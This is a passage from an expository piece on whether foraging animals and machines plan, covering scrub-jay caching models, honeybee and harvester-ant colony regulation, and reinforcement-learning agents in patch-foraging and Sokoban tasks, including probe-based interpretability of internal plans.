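Scrub-jays also appear to plan against thieves. If another jay watches them store food, they often return when alone and hide it somewhere else. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that only jays that have stolen food do this, and suggests that they use that experience to protect their own food.

A computer model by van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, produces the behaviour without any such reasoning. Its virtual bird remembers where it has stored and searched for food, but not whether another bird was watching. The model works as follows:

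1. An onlooker causes stress, and stress makes the bird dig up some of its worms immediately and hide them again.
2. Each hiding leaves a memory, so the bird now remembers storing worms in places that are empty.
3. Hours later and alone, it searches those places and finds nothing, which causes more stress.
4. If failures make up more than 60 percent of its remembered searches around its hiding places in a tray, weighted by the strength of each memory, the bird moves the next worm it finds there.

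For example, a bird with equally strong memories of seven failures and three successes has a failure share of 70 percent, so it hides the worm again. If it remembers five of each, the share is 50 percent and it does not hide the worm again.

The virtual birds reproduced three findings from real scrub-jays. They moved more food after being watched than after storing alone, and more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one had. They also moved a larger share of the food they had stored near the onlooker than of the food they had stored farther away. Van der Vaart and colleagues had given the virtual birds a preference for storing far from onlookers, which the researchers assumed came from earlier experience. The tray near the onlooker therefore held fewer worms, so searches there failed more often.

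Some of this success is built in, because Van der Vaart and colleagues assumed that dominant onlookers cause more stress and tuned several settings to data from real birds. A less obvious result is that a simulated bird with no memory of being watched can still behave hours later as if it remembered. The model also makes testable predictions, including that any source of stress should make jays store or move more food.

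Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this prediction with eight birds. After the jays had stored an average of about 14 peanuts in a tray, the experimenters secretly removed them all. The jays then searched the emptied tray and could store new peanuts. In the comparison condition, they searched a tray where they had never had food to store. The jays did not store significantly more after losing their peanuts than in the comparison condition (p = 0.73), but they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the emptied tray than in the comparison tray.

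In another experiment, the same birds stored peanut halves in a single tray, some while watched and some in private. Marks on the nuts let the experimenters tell the two groups apart. Later the jays mostly moved the nuts they had stored while watched. The stress model cannot easily explain this, because in that model a bird judges its risk of loss for the tray as a whole.

Thom and Clayton's results make this particular model unlikely, although they did not measure stress itself or count how often the birds moved food during the first session, the step that is supposed to confuse their memory. A different simple rule could still fit the results, such as moving whatever the bird stored while it felt uneasy. That rule requires the bird to link each hiding place with a feeling, but not to predict theft.

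### Simulated jays that learn and simulated jays that plan

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built a more general model and tested it on simulated versions of 28 published experiments. Eleven of these concerned planning, including Raby's and Correia's. The main model combines model-free learning with a memory of what the bird stored, where and how long ago.

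Three parts of this model determine what the simulated bird does. The bird has a separate hunger level for each food, which falls after it eats that food and rises again later. Its memory records which food was hidden in each tray and how long ago. It also has a storing weight, w, for each combination of food and place, and a higher weight makes it more likely to store that food there.

The storing weight can change when the bird searches for food it has stored:

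- If the food is gone or has gone bad, w falls by a fixed fraction.
- If the food is fresh, w rises by α × p × (1 − w), where α is a learning rate and p is how much the bird currently wants to eat that food.

The second change can produce Correia's result. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting weight of 0.4, finding a food the bird wants (p = 0.9) raises that food's weight by 0.27, while finding one it has just filled up on (p = 0.2) raises the weight by only 0.06. The next time the bird stores food, it therefore tends to choose what it wanted at recovery, even if it is tired of that food at the time.

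To explain Raby's result, the model also needs a way to learn without recovering food. While the bird is very hungry for a food, its storing weight for that food slowly rises at any storing place it can see:

rate of change in w = (1 − w) / τ,

where τ sets the speed. With τ at 300 minutes and a starting weight of 0.2, six hungry hours spread over three mornings raise the weight for the room without breakfast to 0.76. In the other room the bird soon eats and the weight hardly changes.

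The same mechanism can explain Raby's second experiment, which used peanuts and kibble. A jay that eats peanuts for breakfast is still hungry for kibble, so its weight for kibble rises in the peanut room. The experiment rules out an association between a room and hunger in general, but it doesn't rule out this model, which has a separate association for each food.

Brea and colleagues compared this model with one that plans by replaying memories. The planning bird records the trays it encounters, how hungry it was each time and whether it found food. Before storing an item, it looks for past moments that resemble the last few events. It then replays up to six events that followed each match and checks what happened at the tray it is considering. It becomes more likely to store there if it was hungry there or found fresh food, and less likely to if the food had gone.

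In one experiment by Selvino de Kort and colleagues, jays stored worms in tray A and later found them in tray B, where the experimenters had moved them. After two such rounds, the birds preferred to store in B. The learning model reproduces this preference because each failed search lowers the weight for A. The planning model reproduces it because the bird replays the failed searches before it decides.

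Brea and colleagues also removed parts of the learning model one after another to see which experiments each part was needed for.

| Model | 5 satiety experiments | 11 memory experiments | 11 planning experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning model | good match | good match | good match |
| Planning by replay | good match | good match | good match |
| Storing weights fixed | good match | good match | worse |
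| Memory of stored food also removed | good match | worse | worse |
| Hunger also removed | worse | worse | worse |

The remaining experiment was a control. The model can explain the planning experiments if the bird learns its storing weights, but not if the weights are fixed. Adding explicit planning did not improve the model's fit to the results.

Even where the match was "good", the learning model reproduced the pattern of significant and non-significant results in only about half of its runs when it simulated as many birds as the real experiments used. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85 to 90 percent of the most important tests. Brea and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the original samples were small, and suggest this as a reason for the failure with Canada jays.

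They also adjusted the model's settings separately for almost every experiment, which gives the model considerable freedom to fit the data. They found that the models could not capture how much the results varied between experiments when all 28 shared one set of settings, and they attribute this to unmeasured influences such as the season. The comparison shows that planning is not necessary to explain the results, but jays may still plan, since the planning model fits about as well and other planning models are possible.

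### What would count as planning

In Raby's experiment, the birds could not learn from recovering the food they stored. In Correia's, what the birds wanted at the time of storing differed from what they would want later. In Amodio's, the schedule was set so that a storing rule and a plan predicted different choices. A convincing test needs all three features and must also check whether the animal expects a particular future event.

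Scrub-jays may not distinguish between a near and a distant future when they store food. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that the birds showed no preference for trays they could recover sooner, with delays from 7 minutes to 49 hours. They may value food equally after any of these delays, or they may not represent the delay. Jays storing more food for tomorrow in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that they are thinking about tomorrow.

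In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose one of five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The researchers conclude that the crows planned. Always picking the most valuable object will not work if the right object depends on which apparatus the crow saw. But a crow could still succeed by remembering the apparatus and picking the object it associates with that apparatus.

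Researchers have a similar problem when they study memory. Zentall recommends asking an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, pigeons learned to report with coloured keys whether they had just eaten. When researchers asked them without warning during another task, they answered correctly more than 66 percent of the time. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* applies the same idea to jays. This method tests memory, but researchers can adapt it to test planning by giving the animal unexpected news about its future.

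For example, an experimenter could use a coloured light each evening to signal which of two rooms a jay will be in the next morning. Neither room ever has breakfast, and during training the bird gets only powdered food. On the test evening, one of the lights comes on and the bird gets whole nuts for the first time. Both rooms have the same history, so the spreading rule and the association with hunger predict equal stores in each, while a planner should store more in the room it will be in the next morning.

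A jay might also go to that room because the light reminds it of the place. To test this, a second group could have the same lights but get breakfast in both rooms. The light would still draw those birds to one room, but a jay that plans would have no reason to store extra food there. A stronger preference for the signalled room in the group without breakfast would be the evidence for planning.

The test would need many more birds than the earlier ones did. If the light shifted storing within the first group half as strongly as breakfast did in Raby's experiment, researchers would need about 30 jays for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing the two groups would require more.

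## Ant and honeybee colonies: collective foraging without a planner

A honeybee forager usually knows only one patch of flowers, and no bee in the hive keeps track of them all. Yet a colony sends most of its foragers to the best patches it has found, and redirects them within hours when conditions change. Harvester ant colonies, which collect seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest, adjust their number of active foragers from minute to minute, although no ant knows how much food there is.

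### From the flowers to the dance floor

Camazine, in *Collective Intelligence in Insect Colonies by Means of Self-Organization*, describes how honeybees choose between nectar sources as a cycle:

1. A forager returns to the hive and hands its nectar to a food-storer bee.
2. It then abandons its source, goes back to it, or first performs a waggle dance, whose direction and duration indicate where the source is. The better the source, the more likely the bee is to dance and the less likely it is to abandon the source.
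3. A bee without a source wanders onto the dance floor, an area near the hive entrance, and follows the first dancer it meets.
4. It flies out, finds the source and joins the cycle.

The forager judges its source without comparing it to any other. To find out what it measures, Seeley (1994), in *Honey bee foragers as sensory units of their colonies*, trained bees to visit feeders 250 and 550 metres from the hive. He then estimated how sweet the near feeder had to be for both groups to dance equally. At that sweetness, the bees from the far feeder gained about twice as much energy per trip and about 10 percent more per second, but almost the same amount per unit of energy spent (45.2 compared with 45.1 in one trial, and 57.9 compared with 56.7 in the other). Seeley concluded that bees judge a source by its energetic efficiency, not by the intake rate that the basic patch model assumes. Two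 trials are a small sample for distinguishing measures that differ by 10 percent, but their results agreed.

The time a forager waits to unload also affects recruitment. Waits lengthen when loaded foragers arrive faster than storers can serve them, so a long wait usually means that the colony is already taking in a lot of nectar. *Intelligent Decisions from the Hive Mind* (2010) models this search for a storer, with short waits leading to more recruitment and long waits to less. Observations of real bees fit this. *How bees tune their dancing* reports that foragers at a source of constant quality are more likely to dance when the colony's intake is low. A forager that returns from a rich source but can't find a storer performs a different dance, the tremble dance, after which more bees process nectar and recruitment drops.

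Seeley found that dancers spread their dances over much of the floor, which mixes the dances for different sources, so a recruit follows roughly a random sample rather than picking the best dance. A rich source gets more recruits only because its foragers dance for longer.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can shift foragers between sources. A colony has 200 foragers, and its two sources have just swapped quality. In each round, a fifth of the bees at the poor source abandon it, and a fifth of the bees without a source find one by following a dance. A bee from the rich source dances ten times as long as one from the poor source.

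| Rounds since the swap | Bees at the rich source | Bees at the poor source | Bees without a source | Share of dancing for the rich source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 90 | 98 | 57% |
| 2 | 38 | 69 | 93 | 84% |
| 4 | 69 | 48 | 82 | 93% |
| 6 | 99 | 33 | 68 | 97% |
| 8 | 124 | 21 | 54 | 98% |

At the start, the poor source has more than seven times as many bees as the rich one, but the 12 bees at the rich source already do more than half of the dancing. Each bee they recruit adds to the dancing for the rich source.

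### Two feeders that swapped quality

In 1991, Thomas Seeley, Scott Camazine and James Sneyd published an experiment that gave a real colony this problem. They put one feeder 400 metres north of the hive and another 400 metres south, and trained 12 bees to visit the north feeder and 15 to visit the south one. They then changed the feeders' sugar concentrations, given here in moles per litre.

| | Day 1, 8:00 to 12:00 | Day 1, 12:00 to 16:00 | Day 2, 8:00 to 12:00 | Day 2, 12:00 to 16:00 |
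| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North feeder | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| South feeder | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

On the first morning the colony concentrated on the south feeder. Soon after the noon switch, the number of bees visiting it fell sharply, and the north feeder became the busier one during the afternoon. Camazine reports that equations for the cycle, using rates of dancing and abandoning measured in real bees, closely reproduced the first day's results.

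The second day was harder to explain. De Vries and Biesmeijer (1998), in *Modelling collective foraging by means of individual behaviour rules in honey-bees*, simulated each bee separately, taking most of its rules from Seeley's observations. Their first version did not reproduce the results of either day. On day 1, simulated visits to the south feeder did not drop straight after the switch, because every bee that had just found the feeder went back to it. They therefore made a newly discovered source hard to find again until a bee had visited it a few times.

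On the second morning, real bees visited the south feeder in growing numbers, although it now held weak syrup. The simulated bees did this only after de Vries and Biesmeijer let them remember when and where they had found their richest food and check that place at the same time the next day. Other experiments support this assumption by showing that bees can associate a time of day with a colour and scent. Individual memory therefore seems to help the colony adapt, even though no bee remembers and compares both feeders' histories.

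A good fit does not prove that real bees use these rules. De Vries and Biesmeijer added the extra rules to match this experiment, and they warn that quite different rules for individual bees can produce similar patterns in the colony. The drop after the switch might also have occurred because bees saw from a distance that few others were landing. Becher, Grimm and colleagues (2014) later used the same experiment to test the foraging part of *BEEHAVE*, a much larger model of a colony.

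### The same bees in a different colony

After building a working model, de Vries and Biesmeijer changed its settings one at a time. In the standard version, a bee had a 7 percent chance of abandoning the weakest syrup after each trip. When they set that chance to zero, the bees stayed at the south feeder after the switch and few moved to the better one.

Setting it to 20 percent also caused problems, because bees then had a 5 percent chance per trip of abandoning the north feeder on the first morning, when its syrup was slightly stronger. If a bee makes 50 trips in a morning, that leaves about one of the original 12 still visiting by noon. Almost no bee was there to discover that the feeder had become rich, so recruitment in the afternoon was very slow.

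A bee that keeps returning to a mediocre feeder could collect more sugar elsewhere, but it also monitors that feeder for the colony. Recruits need about five search flights of roughly 15 minutes each to find an advertised source, so a colony can save a lot of time if a few bees already know the way.

The number of bees matters too. With 100 to 250 simulated foragers, the colony moved to the better feeder each time, but with 50 it largely failed to, even though every bee followed the same rules. Knowing the rules is therefore not enough to predict whether a colony will forage well, because that also depends on how many bees are dancing, following and searching at once. By contrast, a biologist can calculate how well the wasp's leaving rule works in a given habitat by considering one wasp at a time.

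Because no bee compares sources, a colony can be slow to shift to a better one. In one version of their model, De Vries and Biesmeijer kept the weaker feeder at 1.5 moles of sugar per litre, a concentration at which real bees had never abandoned a feeder. The simulated bees therefore stayed with it even when a feeder with 2.5 moles per litre was available, and the better feeder attracted foragers only slowly. The model left out the time returning foragers wait for a storer bee to take their nectar, and including it might have helped the colony shift. Seeley found that when food is plentiful, bees demand a better source before they dance.

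A bee can also give a stop signal, which may cause a dancer to quit and could help the colony leave a patch that has deteriorated. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes foragers giving the signal to bees dancing for a source where the foragers have met danger. Earlier experiments had provoked the signal by crowding a feeder, but Nieh (2010) found that bees returning from uncrowded feeders also gave it. Crowding therefore can't be the only trigger, and biologists know little about the others.

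A recent model extends the argument to food bees pass to each other by mouth. In *Chemotactic recruitment offsets congestion in honeybee trophallaxis* (2026), bees that have just been fed release a scent, and hungry bees walk towards it. The scent is strongest around donors that feed bees quickly, so hungry bees gather there without comparing donors. If fed bees stay too long, they crowd the donor, and if they leave too soon, the scent fades before others can follow it. Some intermediate rate of leaving feeds the colony fastest, but the model doesn't explain how bees would come to leave at that rate. Natural selection could set it, since colonies whose bees leave at a better rate would raise more offspring.

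### How close to the best allocation

Real flower patches yield less per bee as more bees visit them, which makes it harder to say how many should go to each. Suppose each of n bees at a patch collects

q / (1 + n/k)

units of nectar per hour, where q is what a bee would get there alone and k measures the size of the patch. Foragers who do well recruit and foragers who do badly leave, so in a simple version of the feedback the numbers settle when bees in both patches do equally well. But each extra bee also reduces what the others collect. It adds only

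q / (1 + n/k)²

to the colony's total, and the colony collects most when this second quantity is equal in both patches. The table applies both conditions to 100 bees and compares them with an even split. The smaller patch in the first row has a k of 50, as do all the patches in the other rows.

| The better patch is | Bees under the feedback | Best allocation | Feedback, share of maximum | Even split, share of maximum |
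| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| three times as large, equally rich | 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 | 100% | 94% |
| equally large, 2.25 times as rich | 88 and 12 | 70 and 30 | 96% | 96% |
| equally large, nine times as rich | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 100% | 83% |

The feedback distributes bees optimally when patches differ only in size. When one patch is moderately richer, too many bees go to it, and the colony collects no more than if it had ignored quality. The loss is only 4 percent of the maximum because, here too, small departures from the best distribution barely change the total. The feedback is most useful when one patch is far better than the other.

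This description simplifies the bees' system, since real foragers respond to energetic efficiency and to how long they wait at the hive. Feeder experiments like Seeley's can't test it, because his feeders supplied as much syrup as the bees could carry. Extra bees therefore did not reduce the others' share in the same way.

### Ants at the nest entrance

Red harvester ant colonies mainly have to control how many ants are out foraging, which is simpler than dividing foragers between fixed sites. Wind and floods scatter the seeds the ants eat, and one ant can carry a seed home alone, so a trail to the spot would be of little use.

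A forager almost always keeps searching until it finds a seed and then goes straight home. When seeds are plentiful, trips are short, so ants return at a high rate. In a narrow tunnel just inside the entrance, returning ants touch antennae with ants waiting to leave. The more often a waiting ant is contacted this way, the sooner it goes out.

Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013) put artificial ants into nests to test what the waiting ants respond to (*Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*). Foraging increased only if the artificial ants carried both the odour of a forager and the odour of food. An ant that returns without a seed should therefore have little effect on foraging.

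Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned the process into a formula. In each short time step, the rate at which ants leave is

new rate = old rate − q × (ants that just left) + c × (ants that just returned with food) − d.

Each returning ant raises the departure rate by c, and each departing ant lowers it by q because the next ant takes time to reach the front of the tunnel. The constant d makes the rate fall when few ants return, though never below a small minimum. The actual number of departures varies randomly around this rate.

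Prabhakar and colleagues set q to 0.05, d to zero and the minimum departure rate to 0.01 ants per second. If c is also 0.05 and 0.8 ants return per second, the departure rate settles at 0.8, because each return raises the rate as much as each departure lowers it. If returns stop, the rate falls by an average of 5 percent per second, to about 0.29 after 20 seconds and 0.04 after a minute. Once returns resume, it recovers almost fully in about a minute. The colony therefore responds quickly to a lasting change, while a gap of a few seconds between returning ants has little effect.

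To test the model, the researchers filmed 62 trials at colonies in New Mexico. In each 20-minute trial, they stopped returning foragers from reaching the nest for about three minutes. Fewer ants left during the interruption, and departures picked up again after a lag. The simulation reproduced this pattern with the observed returns as input.

Prabhakar and colleagues chose c separately for each trial to fit that trial's departures, so the simulation does not predict the overall departure rate. The timing is a better test, because c sets how strongly the ants respond, not how quickly. The simulated departures followed the returns more closely than the real departures did. This match improved in the simulation when more ants were foraging, but the improvement was not significant in the real colonies. They suggest that each nest's shape and the weather account for some of what the formula does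 not explain.

An ant may need even less information than such models assume. Colonies of another ant species forage less often as they fill up with food, and a 2018 analysis implied that each forager decides when to go out by sensing how much food it is carrying and how quickly that changes. The same laboratory has since revised this explanation. In *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* (2023), Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues reanalysed the foragers' paths through the nest and found that a simple movement rule could produce the same pattern.

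### Holding back on dry days

A harvester ant loses water while it searches in the desert heat, and the colony gets water from the fats in the seeds it eats. Suppose a seed supplies as much water as a forager loses in 30 minutes of searching in humid air or 10 minutes in dry air. A 20-minute trip for that seed then gains the colony water on a humid day and loses it water on a dry one. A rule that depended only on how often foragers return would send ants out equally often on both days.

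The ants' rule also depends on humidity. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* (Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman, 2013) reports 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years, in which each returning forager had more effect on departures when the air was more humid. In the formula, c is therefore lower on dry days.

Colonies differ in how much they restrain their foraging, so biologists can study whether restraint helps them reproduce. Deborah Gordon has followed a population of about 300 colonies since 1985. *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* explains how her group used genetic markers to trace which queens' daughters had founded which colonies. In 2013 Gordon reported that colonies that restrained their foraging in dry conditions had more offspring colonies. Because offspring colonies resemble their parents in how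 they regulate foraging, natural selection could favour a rule that limits it.

This is a correlation, and colonies that hold back may differ in other ways. *The physiology of forager hydration and variation among harvester ant (Pogonomyrmex barbatus)* later reported that foragers from colonies with offspring lost water faster and died sooner in dry conditions than foragers from colonies without any. Foragers from colonies that cut back on dry days also tolerated drying out less well. Colonies may hold back partly because their foragers are vulnerable, in which case restraint would benefit some colonies more than others. The genetic method also counted offspring only through a colony's daughters, not through its males.

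*Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss* classes about 38 percent of colonies as reducing their foraging on dry days year after year, and another 40 percent as doing so in some years. The other 22 percent did not cut back, and sometimes foraged more. Foraging less has a drawback, since neighbouring colonies compete for the same ground.

A colony may have a second limit for emergencies. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes a timeout in which ants stop leaving if no forager has come back for long enough, 20 minutes in its example. This prevents the colony from sending out more foragers if a predator is eating the ones outside. The formula of Prabhakar and colleagues has no such cut-off, because it sets a minimum rate at which ants keep leaving.

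### Ants in a circle

Army ants hunt in large columns. They can barely see, so they find their way mainly by following scent that other ants have laid on the ground. If a group gets separated from its column, the ants at the front may come across the group's own trail and follow it, turning the trail into a loop. Biologists call this circular milling, and the ants can keep circling until they die of exhaustion.

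Every ant in the circle follows the same rule that normally keeps it with its column. The rule works only when the trail leads to something useful, such as the nest or prey. The circular trail doesn't, but each lap adds scent and makes it more attractive. An ant cannot tell whether a trail is strong because it leads somewhere or because the same ants keep walking it.

The other two systems have some protection against this, because a trip renews the signal only if the forager finds food. A harvester ant waiting in the tunnel responds to foragers that smell of food, so ants returning with nothing could not keep sending each other out for long. A honeybee dances according to the current quality of its source and stops when the source runs dry, however many bees followed it there.

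Feedback can also fail because it is too weak. Many ants choose between food sources by laying more scent on the way back from a better one, which draws more ants to it. *Foraging through multiple nest holes* finds that colonies choose less well when their nest has several entrances. One likely reason is that ants using different entrances reinforce different trails, so no single trail gets a large enough lead in scent to attract the rest of the ants.

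## Neural networks trained to forage

Researchers can train a neural network, a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections, on a foraging task and record every step, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of an ant's foraging rule to see how it arose. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the network controls an agent that tries out actions in a simulated world, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to make actions that led to reward more likely.

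An experimenter can also choose whether an artificial agent learns to predict its surroundings and then check whether prediction makes it a better forager, which nobody can do with jays.

### Twelve agents and two patches

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a flat simulated world 32 metres across with two half-spheres as patches. An agent got a reward on every step inside a patch, and each reward was about 1 percent smaller than the last. Outside the patches it got nothing. Entering one patch restored the other to its full yield.

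The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each. The training was model-free, so the agents never had to predict how the world would respond. The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 metres across episodes.

On average, the trained agents left a patch after 121.7 steps, well before it was empty, and then travelled for 57.7 steps. They stayed longer when patches were farther apart, by about 10 steps per metre. The marginal value theorem prescribes longer stays when travel is longer, and starlings behave the same way.

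Each patch darkened from white to black as its yield fell, so an agent could see the current yield, whereas a wasp or a mouse has to estimate it from its finds. The agent still had to learn how dark to let a patch get before leaving, and that this depends on the distance to the next patch.

The agents overstayed by an average of 15.8 steps compared with the theorem. This probably lost them little food. If every journey took 57.7 steps, the best stay would be about 91 steps, and a stay of 121.7 steps would still collect nearly 98 percent of the maximum. Those two stays differ by about 31 steps, rather than 15.8, because Wispinski and colleagues used a more lenient standard. They measured overstaying from the point at which the patch's yield fell to the agent's own average intake. That point comes later for an agent that overstays or wanders, because its average intake is lower.

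### Discounting as a reason to stay

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which makes the current patch look better than one that yields rewards only after a journey. The table shows the size of this effect for the average journey of 57.7 steps, with illustrative discount factors.

| Discount factor per step | Weight of a reward after the journey | Best stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
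| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | 91 steps |
| 0.995 | 75% | 103 steps |
| 0.99 | 56% | 118 steps |

Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount factors. The agents that discounted future rewards least also overstayed least. When the researchers recalculated the optimal stay using each agent's own discount factor, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero.

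The average error is small partly because opposite errors cancel out. Even after accounting for discounting, the agents stayed too long when patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. They stayed longer when patches were farther apart, as they should, but the increase was too small.

The experiment still helps us understand overstaying in animals. Researchers can only infer an animal's discounting from its choices, often the same choices they want to explain. Here they set the discounting directly, and changing it shifted the agents' behaviour in the expected direction.

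### Activity that climbs before a departure

Neurons in foraging monkeys respond more strongly as the monkeys get closer to leaving a patch, so Wispinski and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their agents. They examined the 256 memory units of one agent over 3,790 patch visits, and report consistent results in several others.

In one example unit, activity climbed faster early in visits that turned out to be short, but it reached roughly the same level before most departures. When patches were farther apart, activity had further to climb, which would delay departure. In the monkeys, the climb was also slower when travel took longer, but the researchers found no significant slowing in the agent.

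The resemblance is real but weak. Twenty steps into a visit, the speed of the climb accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in whether the agent left early or late. The researchers also searched the activity of the network's 256 units for patterns like those in the monkeys, and a search that large is likely to find some. They did not change the activity to see whether the agent left sooner, and they caution that the agents may use some other mechanism.

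### A comparison that seems to favour prediction

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared three learning algorithms on a similar task in a two-dimensional world. The two patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and they again darkened as their yield fell by about 1 percent per step.

One algorithm, DreamerV2, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. It then trains the agent partly on sequences of events that the world model generates. The other two, PPO and R2D2, are model-free. The researchers trained agents with each algorithm for 1.5 million steps and tested the best ones 25 times on each map.

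DreamerV2's stays were close to the theorem's optimum on all four maps, though usually a little too long. PPO stayed much too long. Its stays were longest where the patches were closest together, although the optimal stay is shortest there. It also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 took fairly direct routes. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, not reward maximisation alone, drives efficient patch leaving.

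| | DeepMind agents | DreamerV2 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training includes a world model | no | yes | no |
| Training steps | 120 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Agent can see the current yield | yes | yes | yes |
| Stays | near the optimum on average, after allowing for discounting | near the optimum | far too long |

The DeepMind agents foraged well without a world model, which rules out the strong conclusion that good foraging depends on one. However, they had 80 times as much training. An agent with a world model can practise on imagined events, so it may need fewer real ones. Stopping both agents after 1.5 million steps therefore favours DreamerV2, which has a world model, and the result may show only that prediction speeds up learning. Fast learning is still valuable to an animal, which has only one lifetime to learn.

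The algorithms' settings are another possible explanation. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune them for any of the three, and R2D2's complete failure suggests that its settings were poorly suited to the task. Reward also does little to guide a learner to the best stay. With patches 3 squares apart, the best stay is about 24 steps, but an agent that stays 48 steps still collects about 95 percent of the maximum. Kilpatrick and El Hady found a similar difficulty in a much simpler model-free learner, which fell short largely because it did not settle on the best giving-up time.

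Discounting, which Fonseca and colleagues left out of their calculation, explains little of PPO's overstaying. The journeys were so short that a discount factor of 0.99 would lengthen the best stay by only three or four steps, even on the map with the longest journey.

PPO's wandering may matter more, because Fonseca and colleagues calculated the best stay from the distance between patches, assuming that an agent covers one square per step. If an agent wanders so much that a 3-square journey takes 30 steps, its best stay rises from 24 steps to about 69. Part of PPO's overstaying could therefore be a sensible response to its slow travel. But PPO wandered more on the maps with longer distances, so wandering can't explain why it stayed longest where the patches were closest.

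A fairer test would use the same network with and without the world model, tune both versions, and train each until it stops improving.

### DreamerV2 imagines in training, not when it acts

Even if the world model caused DreamerV2's success, the agent may not plan while it forages. DreamerV2's learning is model-based because it uses imagined sequences to train its policy, the part of the network that selects actions. The trained policy does not plan, because it chooses each action directly from a summary of what the agent has seen, without first imagining and comparing several futures.

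Each imagined sequence in this experiment covered 15 steps, which was shorter than the optimal stay on any of the maps. The agent therefore could not imagine a whole visit and the next journey in one sequence. Beyond those 15 steps, it relied on a learned estimate of future reward, much as a model-free agent does.

The world model still affects the agent's choices during foraging, because it produces the summary that the policy uses. Learning to predict may have made that summary more useful, including as a record of where the patches are. That would fit DreamerV2's direct routes.

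Fonseca and colleagues go further and see signs of planning in what they call the agent's "dreams". After training, they had the world model predict 50 steps ahead and turned its predictions into pictures, which correctly showed patches darkening and the agent moving between them. This shows that the network had learned how its world works, but not that the agent left a patch because of these predictions. An experimenter could test whether the predictions affect leaving by altering them and watching whether the agent leaves at a different time.

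### Model-free training can produce a planner

The DeepMind agents had no world model, but they may still have planned. "Model-free" describes how the algorithm trains the network. A network trained this way could learn to make predictions and compare them if that increased its reward.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether a forager plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent saw only the 9 by 11 squares around it, and it had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food in one place ran out for a while, so the agent had to move on and return later.

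In an unfamiliar world, the agents first travelled in widening loops around their starting point. Later they went straight back to feeding places they had found. Agents with a memory did much better than agents without one. In large worlds, agents did worse when they were not also trained to estimate their own position.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this behaviour "planning-like". An agent that returns directly to a remembered feeding place might be comparing possible routes and outcomes, or it might have learned to head for a place where it has found food before but has not eaten recently, which requires memory but not planning.

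In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps.

Bush and colleagues studied a network that was trained model-free for 250 million steps and performs three rounds of computation before each move. They would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

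The researchers first looked for information about future moves in the network. The network stores 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three layers. They trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The probe calculates five scores for each square, one for each of the four directions from which the player might next enter it and one for never entering it again. Another probe does the same for the directions in which the player will push boxes.

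The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes given only the visible board. Their predictions for all the squares, taken together, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network had therefore computed much of its route before moving.

To see how the routes developed, Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded routes matched the player's later moves better as the rounds went on. In the examples they show, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked.

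A route in the network's activity might only accompany the player's choice without causing it. The researchers tested this on puzzles with a short route, which the player normally took, and a longer one. If g stands for the 32 numbers at a square and w for the weights for one answer, the score for that answer is w · g. Adding w to the numbers raises the score:

w · (g + w) = w · g + |w|².

They used this to write "never" on squares of the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. If the network acts on its internal route, the player should now take the long route. The table shows how often this worked in the final layer, over 200 puzzles of each type.

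| Route the researchers tried to change | Using the probe's weights | Using random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the researchers changed the plan, the player's moves changed with it, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in behaviour or activity. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest, and comes mainly from selected examples of it abandoning a bad route.

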